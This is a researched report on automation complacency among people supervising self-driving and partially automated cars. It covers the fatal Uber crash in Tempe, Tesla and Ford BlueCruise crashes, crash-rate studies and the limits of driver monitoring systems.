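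People who score high on the questionnaire do sometimes perform worse. Gawron reports a 2001 NASA study by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students monitored an automated system while steering and managing fuel by hand. High scorers did worse at monitoring, but also at steering. If they had only moved their attention from the automated task to the manual ones, their steering should not have suffered. Students' scores also correlated strongly with proneness to boredom (0.60) and with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs (0.71). The questionnaire may therefore identify people who are inattentive in general.

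Merritt and colleagues wrote ten questionnaire items about using and monitoring automation under a heavy workload, and tested them on 475 people online. Responses to the monitoring items correlated with how often people said they would check a machine in imagined situations (|r| = 0.42), accounting for about 18% of the variation in those estimates. Both measures came from the same survey, and nobody observed the respondents supervising a real machine.

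## The Uber test-car death in Tempe

Uber filmed the people who supervised its test cars, so the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, left an unusually full record of a supervisor at work. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car, a modified Volvo XC90, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car's supervisor, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, sat in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

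Uber wanted its software to drive without human help on roads the company had mapped in advance, which would be Level 4 automation. Until the software was ready, an operator had to watch the road constantly and take over in an emergency, with or without a warning. Vasquez therefore had much the same duties as the driver of a Level 2 car.

### The last six seconds

The software had been driving for 19 minutes when it first detected Herzberg, about 350 feet ahead. It never labelled her as a pedestrian.

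| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 44 | None yet | Vasquez looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Radar detects Herzberg; the software predicts no path for her |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | The software predicts that the object will stay still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Same prediction |
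| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | The software predicts travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | The prediction switches too |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | The software predicts that the bicycle will stay still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | The software predicts travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | The object is partly in the car's path; the software plans to steer around it |
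| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Steering around is no longer possible; the software holds back braking for one second |
| about 1 | about 43 | Bicycle | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | An alert sounds and the software starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Bicycle | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches off the automation |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | | Vasquez brakes |

The car lost a little speed before the alert only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

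The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. A stable label helped little, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them and operators routinely encountered them.

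When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, its rules prevented it from braking hard. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so they limited braking to 7 m/s² (0.71 g) and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but it did not alert the operator during the wait. It then braked hard only if it could still prevent the collision within the limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact.

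Removing the one-second wait would probably not have saved Herzberg by itself. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. The software needed to predict her path earlier, or a person needed to intervene. The failure was silent until the last fifth of a second, so before then only a person watching the road could have caught it.

### How the operator became the only safeguard

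The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking both switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active and varied Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of 20 simulations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to pass, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The car was also travelling near 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system could detect pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard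 Volvo either avoided it or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber had also removed a second person from the car about five months before the crash. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), the operator at the wheel used to call out pedestrians, signs and other hazards, and a colleague in the passenger seat checked on a laptop whether the software had detected them. Uber then installed a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to one person. The company told the NTSB that the tablet made this practical and that the change let it put more cars on the road. Jonathan Barentine, who trained the operators, told Wired that a lone operator would normally test only more mature software. Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, emailed executives urging them to restore the second operator and reduce the fleet.

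The work left to Vasquez was monotonous. She drove an 11.2-mile loop that she had covered 73 times with the automation on and that Uber's fleet had covered about 50,000 times. On her last trip, the car signaled her to take over once, 19 minutes before the crash. She took the wheel three seconds later and switched the automation back on ten seconds after that.

Every car had a camera facing the operator, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators using their phones between April 2017 and February 2018. With so few checks, the true number was probably higher. Uber fired nine of the 18 and retrained the others. One of those fired, Adam Caplinger, had reported himself for taking a photo at a red light. Managers then showed him video of himself still typing after the car started moving, which he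 didn't remember doing. Vasquez had a clean record and had received a performance bonus, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed her recordings.

### What Vasquez was doing

Before leaving the garage, Vasquez took a phone out of her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. The car then spent 31.5 minutes moving on public roads, and she looked down towards that spot for 34% of that time. Her longest look was on her first loop, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg. It lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough for the car to travel a third of a mile at the 45 mph speed limit. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds.

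Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her bag and that she had been attending to Uber's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it since the takeover 19 minutes before the crash. Hulu's records showed that her personal phone was streaming *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. The phone was outside the camera's view, so no recording shows her watching the programme, but the circumstantial evidence that she was is strong.

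The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The 1993 simulator study only partly fits this description, because its participants became complacent only when they had other work to do. Uber gave Vasquez very little else to do, and she seems to have found a second task herself. But the laboratory sessions were short, and no participant had to watch the same loop of road for months.

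### How much time an attentive operator had

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or reduce its force. The car left a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet from the point of collision. Herzberg was just entering the next lane, where a driver on a straight road would normally look. The NTSB calculated that an operator who braked as hard as possible within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. An operator who spotted her as early as the software did would have had 3.5 seconds to notice her and begin to respond. The NTSB rounded these two figures to a range of two to four seconds.

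That estimate looks cautious. Tempe police determined that the Volvo could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, or 29.6 ft/s². From 44 mph (64.5 ft/s), the stopping distance is

v²/(2a) = 64.5²/(2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

At the end of the NTSB's 1.9 seconds, the car was still about 120 feet from the point of impact. An operator who braked somewhat later, or with less than full force, might also have slowed the car enough for Herzberg to get out of the way.

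It was dark, and the police chief first told reporters that the collision would have been difficult to avoid whether a computer or a person was driving. The video that police released made the road look darker than it was. When officers restaged the scene four nights later, the driver could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. He was travelling at 5 mph and knew what to look for. An operator at 45 mph would have noticed the pedestrian later, but 637 feet leaves a wide margin for that delay.

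A harder problem for the NTSB's conclusion is that supervising a car differs from driving it. Before braking for a pedestrian, a supervisor has to judge whether the car will brake by itself, and Uber expected its operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. For a moment, the supervisor can't tell whether the car will brake late or not at all. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, criticises the police reconstruction for ignoring evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform worse than ordinary drivers. Judging whether the car would brake would have taken some of the two to four seconds, but probably not all of them for someone whose foot was hovering over the brake pedal, as Uber's procedures required.

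### Whose failure was it?

The NTSB identified the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It attributed three contributing failures to Uber's inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. The NTSB also cited as factors Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The state required no application from companies that tested with a person in the car.

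Critics think this order is backwards. Marc Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, agrees with the NTSB that the repeated routine trips made a loss of vigilance inevitable, and finds it inexplicable that the agency then named the supervisor as the cause. The NTSB itself described humans as "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures in its report. Board member Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a statement attached to the report. The day after the board adopted the report, its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, told the US Senate that drivers "are poor at monitoring automation" (Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*).

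Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) opens with the Tempe crash and offers a wider explanation for such verdicts. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator nearest to an automated system is a "moral crumple zone" who protects the technology's reputation by absorbing the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even if that person had little control over it.

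One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They believed there was too much water in the system because the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor and they relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also left a recurring fault in the pipes unrepaired. Newspapers still reported the accident mainly as human error.

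Vasquez fits this description less well than the operators at Three Mile Island. They were watching instruments that gave misleading readings, whereas she had a clear view of the road and could have taken control at any moment by touching the brake or the wheel. She also knew that Uber prohibited phones. Some of her former colleagues, including one whom Uber had fired for using his own phone, told Wired that her conduct was far worse than a brief lapse. Calling her conduct "inevitable" is too strong. Nobody has published figures on how the other operators divided their attention, so it is unclear whether looking down for a third of a trip was common or exceptional.

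But Elish's argument can hold even if Vasquez was partly to blame. Vasquez didn't decide whether the Volvo's brakes stayed on, how many people sat in the car or how often managers checked the video. The NTSB holds her responsible partly because the crash would probably not have happened if she had been watching. The same reasoning applies to Uber, since the crash would probably not have happened if the Volvo's emergency braking had been active. Uber's decisions also affected every car in its fleet, so replacing Vasquez with a more careful operator would have reduced the danger much less than changing those decisions.

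Under its rules, the NTSB doesn't assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. But a reader who sees only the sentence on probable cause will learn that an operator was looking at her phone, and not that most of the NTSB's analysis and its only recommendation to a company concern Uber's management of safety.

### What happened to Vasquez and to Uber

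Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and her office gave no further explanation, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she faced four to eight years in prison. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday (2023)). ABC15, a Phoenix television station, reported that under the plea agreement the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

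Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, and later with her parents and son. The first settlement also avoided a trial that could have set a precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car (Fortune, 2018). Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, and in May 2018 the company closed its Tempe operation and laid off the operators.

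When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December, it had reversed most of the decisions that left Vasquez as the only safeguard. Two people rode in each car again, and no operator could spend more than four hours per shift at the wheel. A driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to track the driver's attention, sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Within nine months, Uber's engineers had overcome the obstacles that had justified switching it off by moving their radars to a different frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority.

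Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. In the company's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and the car stopped in time. This is a weak test because the engineers already knew which situation the software had to handle. In November 2019, Uber was still limiting its road tests to a one-mile loop and a top speed of 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs less than a third of the braking distance it needs at 45 mph.

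## Drivers supervising partial automation

Vasquez was a paid employee whom Uber had trained to watch the road. Carmakers give much the same job to anyone who drives a car with partial automation (Level 2), usually with no training. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, reports that more than half of the new models on sale in the United States in 2023 offered partial automation (IIHS, 2024).

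A Level 2 system can fail without warning. If the software mistakes the edge of an exit ramp for a lane line, it steers along that edge, and the driver has to notice the error from the road ahead or the movement of the car. The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) discusses four crashes of partially automated cars, three of them fatal. The agency had found that the driver was distracted in all four.

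### Mountain View

On the morning of 23 March 2018, Walter Huang, a 38-year-old Apple engineer, was travelling south on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, in a Tesla Model X. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering, had been on for nearly 19 minutes. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*, Huang was in the second lane from the left, and the lane beside him was about to leave the highway as an exit ramp. A paved wedge called a gore opened between the two lanes and ended at a concrete barrier.

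Eight seconds before impact, the Tesla was following another car at about 65 mph. A second later it began to steer left into the gore, according to IIHS's *Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*. By four seconds before impact it was no longer following the other car. Huang had set the cruise control to 75 mph, so the Tesla sped up from 62 mph to nearly 71 mph in the last three seconds before it hit the end of the barrier.

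Huang did not brake or steer. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says*. Investigators couldn't determine exactly why the car had turned left, but they suspected a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine on the cameras and an unusually close car ahead. An attentive driver would have had up to seven seconds to respond, and could probably have steered back even after taking two or three seconds to be sure the car was leaving its lane.

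The NTSB concluded that Huang had relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also blamed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of driver engagement, which was based on force applied to the steering wheel. The car had detected Huang's hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds before the crash, but not in the last six. Its most recent reminders to hold the wheel had come more than 15 minutes earlier (CleanTechnica, *Tesla Model X Sped Up Seconds Before Deadly Crash, NTSB Finds*, 2018).

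Fortune (2020) reported that Huang's car had veered towards the same barrier before, yet he let Autopilot steer past it again. In the simulator experiments, people who had recently seen the automation fail checked it more. Huang's case suggests that seeing a failure doesn't reliably protect a driver, even at the place where it happened, though one driver's behaviour doesn't refute the experiments.

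Another car had crushed the crash cushion in front of the barrier 11 days earlier, and the state had not repaired it. The NTSB found that Huang would probably have survived if the state had repaired the cushion.

### Two trucks in Florida

In the other two fatal crashes, a Tesla drove under a truck's trailer, which sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. Near Williston in May 2016, a truck turned left across the path of a Model S that Joshua Brown was driving on Autopilot. At Delray Beach in March 2019, a truck pulled out from a side road in front of a Model 3 travelling at 69 mph. Neither driver reacted to the truck. The NTSB's reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, both blame the truck driver for failing to give way and the car driver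 for relying too much on automation.

Brown had used Autopilot for 37.5 minutes and had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco. His inattention fits the usual picture of a supervisor whose attention drifts during a long, quiet stretch, but the Delray Beach driver's does not, because he turned on the automatic steering only about ten seconds before the crash. The car detected no pressure on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, in which it travelled about 780 feet. Tesla told investigators that this was too short to trigger a warning (IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash*).

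The driver's lapse began about two seconds after he handed over the steering, too soon for vigilance decrement to explain it. If he relied too much on Autopilot, he must have learned to do so on earlier trips. He may also have switched it on so he could attend to something else.

Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with cross traffic, but it let drivers use it there. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, to develop a way of verifying that carmakers restrict such systems to suitable roads. NHTSA replied that it had "no current plans to develop a specific method". The NTSB later listed that inaction among the contributing causes of the Delray Beach crash.

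### Investigations of Tesla's systems

Unlike the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, NHTSA can force a recall. In April 2024 it closed an investigation of Autopilot after examining 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars to strengthen their checks on driver attention, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had done enough. The problem extends beyond Tesla. Ford's hands-free BlueCruise was switched on during fatal crashes in 2024.

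NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that responds to traffic signals and pedestrians but is still Level 2. In March 2026 the agency upgraded one investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home*. The earlier stage covered about 2.4 million. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and NHTSA is examining whether it detects when glare, fog or dust has degraded their view and warns the driver in time.

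NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine such crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla estimated that an updated detection system might have made a difference in three of the nine. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. A driver facing a low sun knows that visibility is bad but, without a timely alert, has to guess how much the cameras are missing.

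The analysis was still open in July 2026, when NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information with a deadline of 12 August. The agency asked about a 2024 change that turned the degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site Electrek. A separate investigation, opened in October 2025, concerns FSD running red lights and entering oncoming lanes (新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026)).

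Outsiders often can't tell what went wrong in a particular crash. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two cases in which Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the federal records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also complain about redacted records.

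A report that the system was engaged also doesn't establish that it caused the crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and hit a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police the self-driving software was on. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that it was, but adds that the car's data indicated he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. These preliminary findings make a software failure a less likely explanation, but they don't explain why he pressed the pedal.

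### A month with Pilot Assist

Crash investigations cover only drivers who crashed. To learn how people ordinarily behave, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvo S90s to 29 Boston-area drivers for four weeks each for their study *Rinse and repeat*. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, which the drivers could use as they liked. Analysts reviewed highway video and recorded when drivers were handling a phone, using the car's controls, eating, grooming or otherwise busy with their hands and eyes.

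Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the study without being asked to, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between them and group C after both. The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on distracting activities.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
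|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the first two weeks, Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist than when driving by hand, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. From the start, Group C was distracted for about a third of the time it drove with Pilot Assist.

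The increases in groups A and B are weak evidence of growing complacency because they are based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in the last two weeks and was distracted for 24.7% of that time, or about nine minutes. Nearly all of that distraction was eating, grooming and similar activities, while the group's use of phones and car controls fell. Group A's overall increase was not statistically significant.

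Group A's drivers also had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of their time with Pilot Assist in the second half of the study, up from 0.5% in the first. A correction to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives the increase over the month as 17 times. In the 2024 paper, the odds rose roughly tenfold over the month, and the figure of 17 compares the odds with Pilot Assist to those in manual driving during the last two weeks.

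Group C may have been distracted early because it became familiar with the system sooner. Its drivers used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks, compared with about two hours each for groups A and B. But group C's training had also stressed the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. The second update had made the warnings to hold the wheel more urgent, but this evidently did not keep group C attentive.

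Drivers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. If they preferred to use it in light traffic, or when they wanted to eat, that choice, rather than the automation, would explain some of the difference from manual driving.

### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

More distraction need not mean more crashes, because the car might prevent more crashes than its inattentive driver causes. Tesla has published lower crash rates for driving with Autopilot engaged than for driving with only its active safety features. Much of that difference could come from the roads. Interstate highways carried 26% of the miles that Americans drove in 2021 but had only 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*. The crash rate per mile on interstates, relative to all other roads, was therefore

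(10/26) ÷ (90/74) ≈ 0.32

If drivers used a system only on interstates, it would appear to cut crashes by two-thirds compared with driving elsewhere, even if it had no effect on safety. Noah Goodall adjusted Tesla's figures for the amount of freeway driving and found a smaller difference between crash rates with and without Autopilot than Tesla had reported.

Crash rates with and without partial automation are also hard to compare because the drivers differ and sources define crashes differently. People who pay for an optional system may drive differently from those who don't. A company that counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag will record fewer than the police do, and insurers hear about parking-lot bumps that are never reported to the police. Whoever compiles the data must also decide how to count a crash in which the driver took control one second before impact.

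Cicchino tried to avoid some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without partial automation. She used police reports from 17 states on model year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs, and counted only rear-end and lane-departure crashes, which partial automation could plausibly prevent. A ratio below 1 in the table means cars with partial automation crashed less per mile than cars with only the corresponding crash-avoidance feature, either automatic emergency braking or lane-departure prevention. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

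| Cars and type of crash | Highways | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On highways alone, Nissan's system seems to prevent about a quarter of these crashes. But the Nissans with the system did even better on slow roads, where drivers seldom use it and where its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. Something else about the cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Better headlights may be one reason, because the advantage in lane-departure crashes was largest in the dark, and IIHS found that Rogues with the system were more likely to have them.

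The comparison with slow roads is not decisive either, because Cicchino knew the cars' total mileage but not how much of it was on each kind of road. As an invented example, suppose that cars with the system did 60% of their miles on highways and 40% on slow roads, while the others split theirs equally. Two equally safe groups would then show a ratio of 1.2 on highways and 0.8 on slow roads. Correcting for this would change the Nissan rear-end ratios to 0.74/1.2 ≈ 0.62 and 0.57/0.8 ≈ 0.71. If whatever made these cars safer on slow roads helped equally on highways, the system would still account for a reduction of about 13%. A modest difference in mileage shares could therefore hide a real benefit.

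Cicchino also did not know whether the automation was on when a car crashed. The systems were early designs, and the BMW result is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase. She reasonably concluded that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, but her data don't establish that it causes them either. Studies of General Motors' Super Cruise are similarly inconclusive. Drivers braked hard less often with it engaged than without it in similar conditions, but cars equipped with it had about the same crash risk as others.

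Even an excellent partial automation system for highways could prevent only a small share of all crashes. Rear-end and unintentional lane-departure crashes on interstates made up 6% of the crashes that US police recorded in 2021. If drivers used the system for half their time on those roads, it could prevent at most about 3% of all crashes, and emergency braking would already have prevented some of those.

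## How driver monitoring works and where it fails

The crash statistics don't show that partial automation makes up for the distraction that accompanies it, so carmakers and regulators try to limit the distraction. Their main tool is the driver monitoring system, which Uber also used when it resumed testing after the Tempe crash.

### From a glance to a warning

The older kind of monitoring uses a torque sensor, which measures how hard the driver turns the steering wheel. The software treats that force as a sign that the driver is holding the wheel, and treats holding the wheel as a sign of attention. But a hand may rest on the wheel too lightly to register, and in some cars a weight attached to the wheel can register as a hand. A driver can also grip the wheel firmly while looking away from the road, which the sensor cannot detect.

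A camera facing the driver provides more direct evidence. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the camera system on the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, which supports BlueCruise, a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The camera sits on top of the steering column and films the driver's head and eyes. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the instrument panel, the central touchscreen or the footwell. It classifies the driver as attentive only when the gaze is in the windshield zone.

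A timer starts when the driver looks away from the windshield. After five seconds, a message appears on the instrument panel and a chime sounds. If the driver is already looking at the panel, the chime comes three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the system adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, it brakes the car to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines aren't visible.

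The first warning comes after the driver has looked away for five seconds, during which a car at 75 mph travels 550 feet. The timer resets when the software detects a look at the windshield, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver who repeatedly looked at the touchscreen for 4.8 seconds and the road for 0.2 seconds could look away 96% of the time without a warning.

### San Antonio: glances that reset the timer

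On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E using the hands-free driving system BlueCruise hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and the Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been visible from about 1,300 feet away, or 12 seconds before impact. The driver of a car ahead had steered around it.

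The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the touchscreen. The system warned him 29 seconds before impact, and again 8 seconds before, that he had looked away for too long. At the second warning he was still nearly 900 feet from the Honda, far enough for an attentive driver to stop. He evidently looked up, because the warning ended. But he spent four of the last five seconds looking at the touchscreen, in three looks of 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, each followed by a glance at the road of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance at the road reset the timer, and the software classed him as attentive throughout.

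The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate seems to include the entire glance that triggered the first warning, but most of that glance came before the 30 seconds began, so the data establish only about ten seconds of looking away.

A 0.4-second glance can be enough for a driver to spot an expected hazard. In laboratory research that the NTSB cites, people who watched road clips lasting less than half a second recognised most sudden hazards when half the clips contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 57% of the hazards. This is the low-prevalence effect again, and a driver who only glances at the road may miss a car stopped in the middle lane of a highway because such hazards are rare.

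Drivers' attention may also return to the road later than their eyes do. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers steering by hand sometimes met a hazard just after looking back at the road from an in-car display. They took an average of 2 seconds to respond after looking at the display for more than 1.6 seconds, and 1.5 seconds after looking for less than 1.1 seconds. They never crashed after the shorter looks.

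A driver can also keep their eyes on the road while thinking about something else, or see a hazard and expect the car to deal with it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), an international rule for Level 2 systems, states that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement".

### Philadelphia: a phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit a stationary Hyundai on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 72.4 mph and pushed it into a Toyota. The Toyota had broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped to help. Both of those drivers died.

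The monitoring software had recorded with high confidence that the Ford driver's gaze was on the windshield for all of the last five seconds before impact. But the camera's picture from two seconds before impact shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had a man sit in the same posture in a parked Mach-E and look at a phone held in that position, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the software recorded his gaze as on the windshield. The camera points at the driver's face from the steering column, so it can't capture an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield.

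This test shows that the driver could have used a phone without setting off a warning, but not that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash. The NTSB could not examine the phone but considers it likely that she was using it.

### Alcohol, speed and emergency braking

Better gaze tracking might not have prevented the Philadelphia crash. The NTSB estimates that the driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which the state presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. Ford did not design the monitoring camera to detect intoxication or drowsiness. A separate Ford feature infers drowsiness from unsteady steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. In San Antonio, it was the Honda's driver who had been drinking heavily, which may explain why his car was stopped in the lane.

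The Philadelphia driver was also going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The Hyundai would have been visible from at least 524 feet away, which gave her 5 seconds at 71 mph but would have given her 7.9 seconds at 45 mph. She may have had less time, because a car ahead of her swerved around the stopped vehicles and could have blocked her view. BlueCruise did not require drivers to switch on Ford's speed-limit assistance, and even with it on, they could choose a speed up to 20 mph above the limit.

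Neither Ford braked. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for stationary vehicles, because the company feared the system would mistake signs and bridges for cars and brake unnecessarily. The owner's manual doesn't mention this. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, acts only when the combined camera and radar data make a hazard nearly certain. In Philadelphia, the sensors detected the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, at the lowest confidence level.

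From September 2029, a US standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, and to at least start braking at up to 90 mph. The NTSB calculates that a car going 74 mph would hit the vehicle ahead at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. That would reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76%, for a crash at 74 mph, to less than 1%. Such braking would help whether the driver was drunk, distracted or both.

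The NTSB still names the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributes that failure to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and also to alcohol in the Philadelphia crash. It lists the failure of Ford's system to detect the Honda as a contributing factor in San Antonio, and the driver's speed and the design that permitted it as contributing factors in Philadelphia.

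### What drivers learn from reminders

Drivers also adapt to monitoring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Tesla's Autopilot then relied only on a torque sensor to monitor drivers. If the sensor detected no force on the wheel for a short time, Autopilot displayed a reminder, which drivers could clear by nudging the wheel. If they did nothing, the warnings escalated until Autopilot stopped the car and locked them out for the rest of the trip.

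The participants drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose 26%, while the rate of escalations fell 64%. Drivers had learned how long they could wait and what would satisfy the sensor. As the month went on, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after a reminder. In the seconds around reminders, they also looked away from the road and did other things more often.

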